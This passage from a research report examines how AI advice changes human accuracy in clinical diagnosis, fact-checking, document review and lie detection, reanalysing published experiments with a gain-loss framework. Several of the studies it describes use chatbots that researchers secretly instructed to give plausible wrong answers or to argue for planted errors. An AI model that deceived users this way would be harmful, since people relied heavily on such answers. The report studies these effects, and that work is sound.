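The dermatologists look better on the stress test, losing 7 points compared with 17 in the art experiment, but they ignored nine out of ten chances to correct their own mistakes. The tasks and the people differ too much for a direct comparison, but a similar trade-off appears among the participants in the art experiment. Those who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 images where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Someone who ignores the AI completely gets a perfect RSR, so reporting only RSR or only the stress test favors people who ignore the assistant.

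The original dermatology paper, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), has enough detail to connect these measures to the formula. It reports how often each combination of first answer, advice and final answer occurred across 5,352 judgements. The AI was right in 4,237 of them. Within those 4,237, the dermatologists' first answer was wrong in 1,384, and they switched to the right answer in 139, which gives the RAIR of 10%. In six others, they abandoned a right answer that the AI had confirmed. The net improvement is 133 judgements out of 4,237, so *g* is 3.1 percentage points.

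The AI was wrong in the other 1,115 judgements. The dermatologists had started out right in 569 and switched to a wrong answer in 82, for an RSR of 85.6%. (Liu's 85.1% differs slightly because it averages each dermatologist's score.) In three cases they went from a wrong answer to a right one despite the bad advice. The net loss is 79 out of 1,115, so *l* is 7.1 points. Break-even accuracy is about 69%. Since the AI was right 79% of the time, its advice raised the dermatologists' overall accuracy, but only by 1 point.

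A test also needs to measure people's starting accuracy, because low final accuracy may reflect hard problems rather than harm from the AI. In Liu's analysis of an experiment on trip planning, final accuracy when the AI was wrong ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the type of problem. But people had been nearly as inaccurate on the hardest problems before they saw the advice. On average, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 1.6 points.

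A two-step test will probably underestimate the harm if the real assistant shows its answer at once. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than people who see the AI's answer first, and Shi and colleagues suggest that asking for a judgement before showing advice could reduce over-reliance. The test also misses the careful buyer who stops reading too early, because everyone has to do the task alone before the advice appears. It is safer to base the decision on randomised groups who use the assistant as intended, and to run a two-step group alongside them to help explain the result.

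The results also depend on how researchers score responses as right or wrong. The dermatologists rated lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as incorrect. If a doctor moved from 38 to 45 on a benign lesion after bad advice, their answer would change from right to wrong, although they had only become unsure.

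Questionnaires can't replace these measurements. Liu re-examined an experiment on logical reasoning in which a tutorial made people better at judging how well they had done but did not measurably change their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Survey scores for how much staff trust the assistant, or how well they think they use it, could likewise rise without their decisions getting better.

### Error rates that don't match real work

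The dermatologists' AI was right 79% of the time because the researchers had it misclassify 5 of the 24 images to see how doctors would respond to errors. If it had misclassified 8 and the doctors had reacted in the same way, their accuracy with AI support would have fallen by about 0.3 points instead of rising by 1. The headline finding that AI support slightly improved diagnosis therefore depends on how many errors the researchers chose to include.

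The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Among people who got the AI's answer without an explanation, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. This apparent harm depends on how often the AI was right. If participants started out equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, their RAIR of 30% and RSR of 72% imply a gain of about 13 points on the first group and a loss of about 16 on the second. With the AI right 86% of the time, the same behaviour would have raised overall accuracy by roughly 9 points. Accuracy did rise in the hotel-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

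Both teams were studying how people react to errors, so it was reasonable to include enough errors to study. But the overall change they measured shouldn't be read as a forecast. With the formula, the error rate in the test doesn't have to match the one at work. An organisation can add items that the AI gets wrong, estimate *g* and *l* from the enlarged set, and then use the value of *a* from an ordinary sample of its work. The added items should be a random selection of the AI's errors, because *l* will be too high if someone chooses the errors that fooled people most memorably.

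Tests often need extra AI errors added to them, because a good assistant makes few. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 200 ordinary files will contain only about ten mistakes, far too few to estimate the loss. Even published experiments can produce imprecise estimates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when the advice was wrong, people rejected it and got the answer right 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but given the margin of error, the true figure with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%. Explanations may therefore have made no difference to how people handled wrong advice, or they may have done appreciable harm.

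Selection also affected Shi and colleagues' datasets. They kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, because a study of how people and AI can correct each other needs both to make mistakes. They rejected several other datasets because models already got more than 95% right. The AI-alone accuracy of 65% is therefore partly a result of their selection rule, and current models do much better on many tasks. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, with *g* and *l* unchanged, the 0.8-point drop from candidate answers would have been a gain of about 5 points.

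But *g* and *l* will probably change when the model does. A better model makes different mistakes. If its remaining mistakes are on items that people also get wrong, wrong advice can do little further harm, and *l* shrinks. If long stretches of good advice lead people to stop checking, *l* grows. In a chess experiment that Liu analyzed, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions, and then the researchers cut this to 20%. Players had been choosing good moves about 70% of the time. That fell to 21% over the next five positions, then recovered to 33% over the five after that. Their own first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. The partial recovery suggests that players were learning to distrust the AI, so the loss from wrong advice changed within ten positions, even with the same people and the same task.

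An organisation that switches models should measure again, but it can reuse the files, the answer key and the unaided answers, because none of them depend on the AI. It needs to run the new model on the same files and have a new group of staff, who haven't seen those files, work through them with the model's help. It can then regroup the old unaided answers by whether the new model got each file right. The comparison between the old unaided group and the new assisted one is no longer randomised, so this works only while the staff and the kind of work stay much the same.

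## Recognising tasks at risk in clinical work

A hospital can't run an experiment for every AI tool on every ward, so someone has to judge beforehand which uses are likely to make staff worse at weighing conflicting evidence. Diagnosis is an obvious candidate because the evidence about a patient often conflicts. Suppose a man arrives at hospital short of breath. His fever suggests pneumonia, his swollen legs suggest heart failure, and the shadow on his chest X-ray could be either. He may also have both, so the doctor can't stop looking after finding one. Triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, has the same difficulty because a patient can look comfortable while their heart rate rises for hours.

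An AI prediction gives the doctor one more piece of evidence to weigh, and it is often the easiest to read. For example, "Pneumonia: 85%" is much clearer than a shadow on a chest X-ray. But the prediction may be wrong, and the doctor can't tell from the number when it is.

### Easy cases that became hard

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Every case came with a chart of vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

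Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant showing high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other patients, so these figures are not percentages of correct answers. A fall of more than 100% suggests that they reversed the two, and Morey and colleagues report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

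The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. Its misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' advantage on those cases, even though combining their different strengths should have helped.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the annotations had very little influence once the prediction was on the screen as a solid red bar, even when the annotated data didn't support it. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants tried to tell good predictions from bad ones but couldn't do so reliably.

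Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the experiment is mainly evidence about students. It also deliberately included good, mediocre and poor predictions, so hospitals can't use it to estimate how often a real tool would mislead their staff.

### Predictions based on less than the doctor knows

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on patients much like the breathless man. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was contributing. They judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias.

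Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held in practice, clinicians would need about four cases with the standard model to offset each case with the biased one. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have.

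About half of the clinicians also received an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased predictions, these parts had nothing to do with the disease. Jabbour told the magazine that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and discount the predictions. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanations. They may have recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the margin of error ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

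A deliberately biased model might be unusually misleading, so the team's next experiment used a model's actual mistakes on hospital patients. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians and looked at a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong. On those items, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% with the predictions. With the predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments (55%, against 40% without them) and missed more necessary ones (41% against 31%).

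Hiding the bad predictions only partly solved the problem. A second group saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician on those items, and their accuracy was 55%. Unnecessary treatment returned to normal, but clinicians still missed 42% of the necessary treatments. Perhaps they took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this.

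The model in this second experiment used the X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details. The clinicians also had the patient's medical history, current medication and findings from the physical examination, which the model lacked. Nobody has shown that the missing information caused the model's mistakes, but a clinician can find out what information a tool lacks before using it.

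### Fluent advice with planted errors

Those predictions were scores for three diseases, whereas a chatbot can produce any diagnosis, with arguments for it, which might make its errors either more persuasive or easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

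The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Their training did not stop the flawed advice from lowering their scores. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

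The trial had no unaided group, however, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, also lacked an unaided group. The researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time for 72 trained doctors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers computed from ratings by three other AI models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

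The researchers created the errors in this trial, not the newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, so the result concerns how doctors respond to a bad recommendation from any model. A better model would make such recommendations less often.

### Good advice that never reaches the patient

Wrong advice is only part of the problem for patients using chatbots at home. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

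The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot. The groups didn't differ measurably in deciding what to do next. About 43% of all their answers were right, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

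Some information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. In only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later. A relevant condition came up in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and users were hardly any better than chance at picking out the right ones.

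Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now out of date. A current model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because the 2024 models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them.

### Does expertise protect?

Expertise seems to help, but not nearly enough to make wrong advice harmless. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the most direct evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

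| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The table doesn't show the radiologists' accuracy without AI, so some of the drop could reflect harder mammograms, but that wouldn't explain why the gap between the groups widened.

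In the second experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Morey and colleagues, looking across their own work and other studies, say that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a senior doctor's signature as a sufficient check on a tool that misleads junior doctors.

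### Where assistance helped

All of these experiments except the one with the public used a high proportion of wrong predictions. Trials in which doctors receive an AI's ordinary mix of right and wrong answers have mostly found no effect or a benefit.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early study that is now dated, compared 50 physicians, some with GPT-4 and the usual reference sources and the rest with only the usual sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

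Later results are more favourable to AI. NEJM Clinician reports that 92 physicians did significantly better with GPT-4 on five complex cases that involved choosing tests and treatments, though they also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

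Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to separate the gains from the losses. They asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. After giving an answer, the physicians saw one from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites passages in support, and could then change their own. The published counts imply the following:

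| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before | Physicians right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Physicians lost slightly more when CORA was wrong (18 points) than they gained when it was right (16 points). They still did much better overall because CORA was right 87.5% of the time, far above the break-even accuracy of about 53%. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

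The citations made a large difference to which advice physicians accepted. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Those are small numbers, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally. But the physicians were checking the sources, as a careful reader should, and this didn't protect them from error when a passage was about the right disease but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

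Diagnosing rare diseases is another promising use of AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after reviewing an AI's suggestions, but sometimes gave up right answers. They improved most on the rarest diseases, where they had been least accurate on their own and so had few right answers to lose to a bad suggestion.

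*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of a tool that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 conversations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the tool and 62.3% without it. But they had no reference sources when working without the tool, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the tool's maker.

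The trial also shows how easy it is to overestimate over-reliance. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the assisted doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. But doctors working without the tool made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. Most of the matches were therefore probably mistakes the assisted doctors would have made anyway, and the remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

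Consultations took 10.7% longer with that tool, so only better diagnoses would justify using it. By contrast, AI reduced radiologists' work in Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and a single radiologist then read each mammogram, instead of the usual two, unless its score was among the highest. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the standard arrangement, and required 44% fewer readings. Like the tool in Alberdi's study, the software offered an opinion on each image, but it also directed radiologists' time towards the women most likely to have cancer. A hospital short of radiologists might want such a system even if it found no extra cancers.

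### What to look for beforehand

The strongest warning sign is an AI that makes mistakes on cases that staff find easy. A ward can check for this without a full experiment by running the tool on past patients and asking experienced staff which of the patients it got wrong they would have judged correctly. The more patients they name, the more errors the tool's wrong advice could cause.

It also helps to list the information the clinician has and the tool lacks. A model given only the X-ray and blood tests can't take account of swollen legs, a new medicine or something the patient's daughter mentioned at the bedside. For a chatbot, the list should include whatever a worried patient might forget to type.

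The risk also depends on whether a clinician could catch an error without repeating the whole judgement. If software marks a suspected fracture, a doctor can look at that spot on the bone. A percentage risk of collapse gives the doctor no specific finding to check, and a citation helps only if the passage settles the question. The way the tool presents its answer matters too, since the red bar in the nurses' experiment had more influence on the nurses than the data beside it.

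Finally, a tool's errors may be concentrated in one kind of patient. A tool could be right 95% of the time across a hospital but right only half the time for people over 80. It would then be above the break-even accuracy on most wards and below it on the geriatric ward. No experiment has tested how well these signs predict harm, so they are better for deciding which uses to test first than for declaring a use safe.

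## Recognising tasks at risk in fact-checking, lie detection and document search

In fact-checking and document search, the assistant often has information the person lacks, because it has processed the whole file before the person has opened it. A doctor, by contrast, usually knows something about the patient that isn't in the tool's data. When people rely on the assistant instead of looking at the file themselves, they lose the chance to find evidence against a wrong answer, even though that evidence may be only a click away.

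### Answers that replace the search

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 917 people in the US and UK, who answered 8,253 questions about videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. A typical question was what the Louvre thieves had dropped. Each answer was in one of three videos on the screen. Some people got videos of under a minute, and others got videos of up to about four minutes.

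One group had only the videos. A second group also had a chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed them. A third had the same chatbot, but in the last of three rounds the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, which lowered its accuracy from over 90% to about 10%.

The published figures imply these accuracy rates for the longer videos:

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
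|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Working chatbot | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving chatbot | 81% | 17% |

People who had seen the answer for themselves lost 5 points with the deceiving chatbot, while those who hadn't seen it lost about 33. The researchers didn't assign people to watch or not, and careful people probably watched more, so we can't tell from the table how much watching protects someone. But they did assign the chatbots at random, and having one made people watch less. People in the videos-only group had watched the relevant part before about 72% of their answers, compared with less than 40% for people with a chatbot.

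Combining the two effects gives an overall accuracy on the longer videos of roughly 76% with no chatbot, 88% with the working one and a little over 40% with the deceiving one. If people's accuracy rises in a straight line with the chatbot's, the chatbot must be right about 70% of the time for people to do as well as they would without it. This is a rough estimate, because people might respond differently to occasional errors than to a whole round of them.

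Checking would have taken a few minutes at most. Some people did become suspicious. In the last round, people asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part for 14% of answers with the deceiving chatbot, compared with 10% with the working one. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing by asking people how sure they were.

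These questions needed no weighing of evidence unless the video and the chatbot disagreed. Choosing a product is closer to an evaluative task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space (with the seats folded down) for its length. One of the study's two comparisons was between people using an ordinary search engine and people using an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5.

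The last of the five pairs included a Toyota for which the AI tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats *up*, which made the roomier car look smaller. The figure was real but was the wrong measurement for the comparison, like supplier A's price per part in the factory example. People with the AI tool were faster, and about as accurate as the others when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. They could run up to ten searches for each choice, but repeat searches went to the same tool.

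### What counts as working without the AI?

Fact-checkers have sources to consult, so the fair comparison for AI assistance is a person with those sources, not a person guessing. An early experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each from a collection written to fool readers. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

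| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | not compared here |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Compared with people who saw only the claim, those who saw the AI's explanation gained 26 points of accuracy when it was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. Break-even accuracy for the AI is therefore 35%, which almost any assistant would exceed. Compared with people who had the passages, they gained only 8 points and lost 19, so break-even accuracy rises to 70%. GPT-3.5 was barely above that, and people's overall accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), though they were faster with explanations.

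The passages contained everything needed to settle about four claims in five, so reading them usually gave people a way to catch a wrong verdict, though it took a minute and a half. But when the AI was wrong, people who had both the passages and the explanation scored 11 points lower than people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

A more recent experiment is closer to legal or audit review, in which someone checks a table of details that an AI has extracted from documents. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check 15 such details from three articles about threatened animals. The AI had extracted everything correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible errors and replaced about 30% of the details with them.

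One group checked the answers against the full article, which the other groups could not open. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The first two rows below are derived from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
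| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the difference in errors caught is not. People with explanations missed more than half of the errors, though they saved about 20 seconds an answer. The break-even accuracy for explanations, compared with the full article, is about 82%. An extraction tool that is right 95% of the time is well above that, so overall accuracy would rise, but reviewers might still miss most of the errors they are there to catch.

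Two details of the design probably affected the result. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer it was given. Even so, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, which must have helped people catch a few errors. The researchers also left out articles on which people hadn't opened the supporting material, whereas an office has no such filter for reviewers who approve answers without looking at it.

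The explanations reduced accuracy mainly on lists and summaries, where checking means putting together several parts of the article. For single facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. People reviewing AI summaries of contracts or accounts may face a similar risk, though the participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals may be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes tests of assistants for people who check AI-written sentences, but these tests are more relevant to display design than to identifying tasks at risk.

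### When the fact-checker is unsure

An experiment with political headlines gives a reason to doubt that an AI that admits it doesn't know is safer than one that guesses. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true. Some people judged whether each headline was accurate, with no help, with a fact-check by GPT-3.5, or with one written by people. Others said whether they would share each headline.

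GPT-3.5 correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis, counts "unsure" as wrong, as the original researchers did, which makes the AI 52% accurate.

That scoring is reasonable, but it combines two mistakes that affected readers differently. When GPT-3.5 called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. Readers may have taken "it is possible, but I have no information" as mild support. The clinicians in Jabbour's study may have misread hidden predictions in a similar way.

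The researchers measured overall performance as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. The AI's fact-checks lowered this score by 4.5 points, with a margin of error from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise, so they may have had no overall effect. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. Nothing on the screen could show readers that the AI's label was wrong, so they would have had to leave the survey and search to find out.

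GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model that can search the news should give uncertain answers much less often. People's reaction to those answers is the part worth retesting. The experiment also did not test whether people who use such fact-checks for months become worse at spotting false news without them. Monitoring after launch could answer that.

Explaining a wrong verdict may make it more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was deliberately wrong about half the time. Wrong verdicts on headlines changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and people who scored well on a reasoning test weren't reliably protected. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict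 were less convincing. The study's answer key needs checking, though, because one published example treats the true statement that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange as deceptive.

### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

If people rely on bad advice because they overestimate the adviser, telling them how accurate the adviser is should help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts each, with a sworn statement of facts about the real person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's at no cost.

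GPT-4 was right on 56% of the 132 transcripts in the collection. The researchers varied the adviser's accuracy by choosing transcripts on which GPT-4 was right once, twice or three times out of five. They told half the groups how accurate the adviser was. The "before" column below is the final accuracy minus the reported change.

| AI accuracy | Told? | Switched to the AI's answer | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
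|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

People with the worst adviser lost 5 points when they didn't know its accuracy and nothing when they did. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss. Disclosure clearly made people switch less often, but both groups ended up about equally accurate, at 26% and 25%. The informed group happened to start lower, so it had fewer right answers to lose. The 40% adviser provides better evidence that disclosure helps, since the informed group finished 6 points ahead after starting only about 2 points ahead.

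Disclosing the AI's accuracy might have helped more if participants had been free to switch to any contestant, but the rules allowed them only to keep their own guess or take the AI's. With three contestants, an adviser that is right 20% of the time is worse than a random guess. Picking at random between the two contestants it didn't choose would have been right 40% of the time.

Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever adviser they had. The best adviser was as accurate as they expected, which explains why disclosing its accuracy made no difference. The result also suggests that disclosure has limited use in workplaces, because an accuracy figure stops people from overrating a poor tool but doesn't show which of a good tool's answers are wrong. A buyer who is told that an assistant is right 95% of the time has no more reason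 than before to open the inspector's note.

People might learn from experience how good an adviser is, but they seem to need someone to tell them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In some conditions, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. They accepted advice 67% of the time from an AI that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no more likely to reject advice from the bad adviser than from the good one.

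Even feedback didn't fully protect the students. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an AI that had been wrong on all four previous questions still persuaded 61% of people on the fifth, which they had been unsure about. Across all groups, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The instructions had warned everyone that the AI might be wrong, but the students weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had only their own reasoning to test its fluent argument.

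In most jobs, people don't learn the correct answer within minutes. An auditor may learn about a missed fraud years later, or never. An organisation that has tested its AI assistant on old files can at least tell staff how accurate the assistant was, ideally for each kind of task.

### The conditions these tasks share

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Where the contrary evidence was | What checking cost |
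|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | About 10% of the time, then 90% in the deceiving round | In a video on the same screen | Up to a few minutes |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Usually on one car, chosen for that reason | In the car's specifications | Another search |
| Si and colleagues | 22% | Usually in the Wikipedia passages | About 1.5 minutes more |
| Irons and colleagues | 30%, by design | In the article, which two groups couldn't open | About 20 seconds more |
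| DeVerna and colleagues | 4 of 40 headlines, and unsure about 15 | Outside the survey | A search |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 40% to 80%, by design | In a transcript people had already read | Rethinking their answer |

The wrong answers were mostly plausible. The figure for the Toyota's cargo space was a real measurement, and the deceiving chatbot had instructions to cite real moments from the videos. People could sometimes catch a wrong answer when it was visibly faulty. In Si's experiment, when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, about 41% of the time it was because they noticed that it contradicted itself.

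The contrary evidence also took some effort to find, and the largest losses were among people who hadn't seen it. Lie detection is a partial exception. Participants had already read the transcript and the AI gave no argument, but an undisclosed bad adviser still lowered their accuracy by 5 points. Harm therefore doesn't require hard-to-find evidence or persuasive wording, though this loss was small compared with the one in the video experiment.

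Finally, people usually had no sign that a particular item was unusual. Si's participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. The deceiving chatbot switched from reliable to unreliable between two rounds without changing its manner.

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI assistant to find the notice period in a contract. The original clause requires 30 days' notice, but an amendment filed 200 pages later changes it to 90. An assistant that misses the amendment can still quote the original clause word for word and give the correct page number. A lawyer who checks the citation finds the quoted clause there and has no reason to keep reading.

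## When people accept the answer without examining the evidence

The lawyer stops at the quoted clause because the assistant has already given an answer and the question seems settled, and so never sees the amendment with the 90-day notice period. Without an assistant, the lawyer would have kept reading until an answer looked secure, and might well have reached the amendment. Having seen nothing that contradicts 30 days, the lawyer may also feel surer of it than someone who had read both pages and had to choose between them.

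People who accept an AI's answer without examining the evidence are likely to spend less time on the task, open fewer sources and repeat the AI's mistakes. Each of these signs can mislead on its own. BCG's consultants finished sooner with GPT-4, but they may have saved that time on typing. Opening a source isn't always a check on the answer. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A repeated mistake counts as copying only if people make it more often with the AI than without it.

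The most direct evidence that people stop examining the evidence early is still the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot were much less likely to watch the part of the video that contained the answer. Someone who opens every document but repeats the AI's mistake may instead be anchoring on the AI's answer.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong

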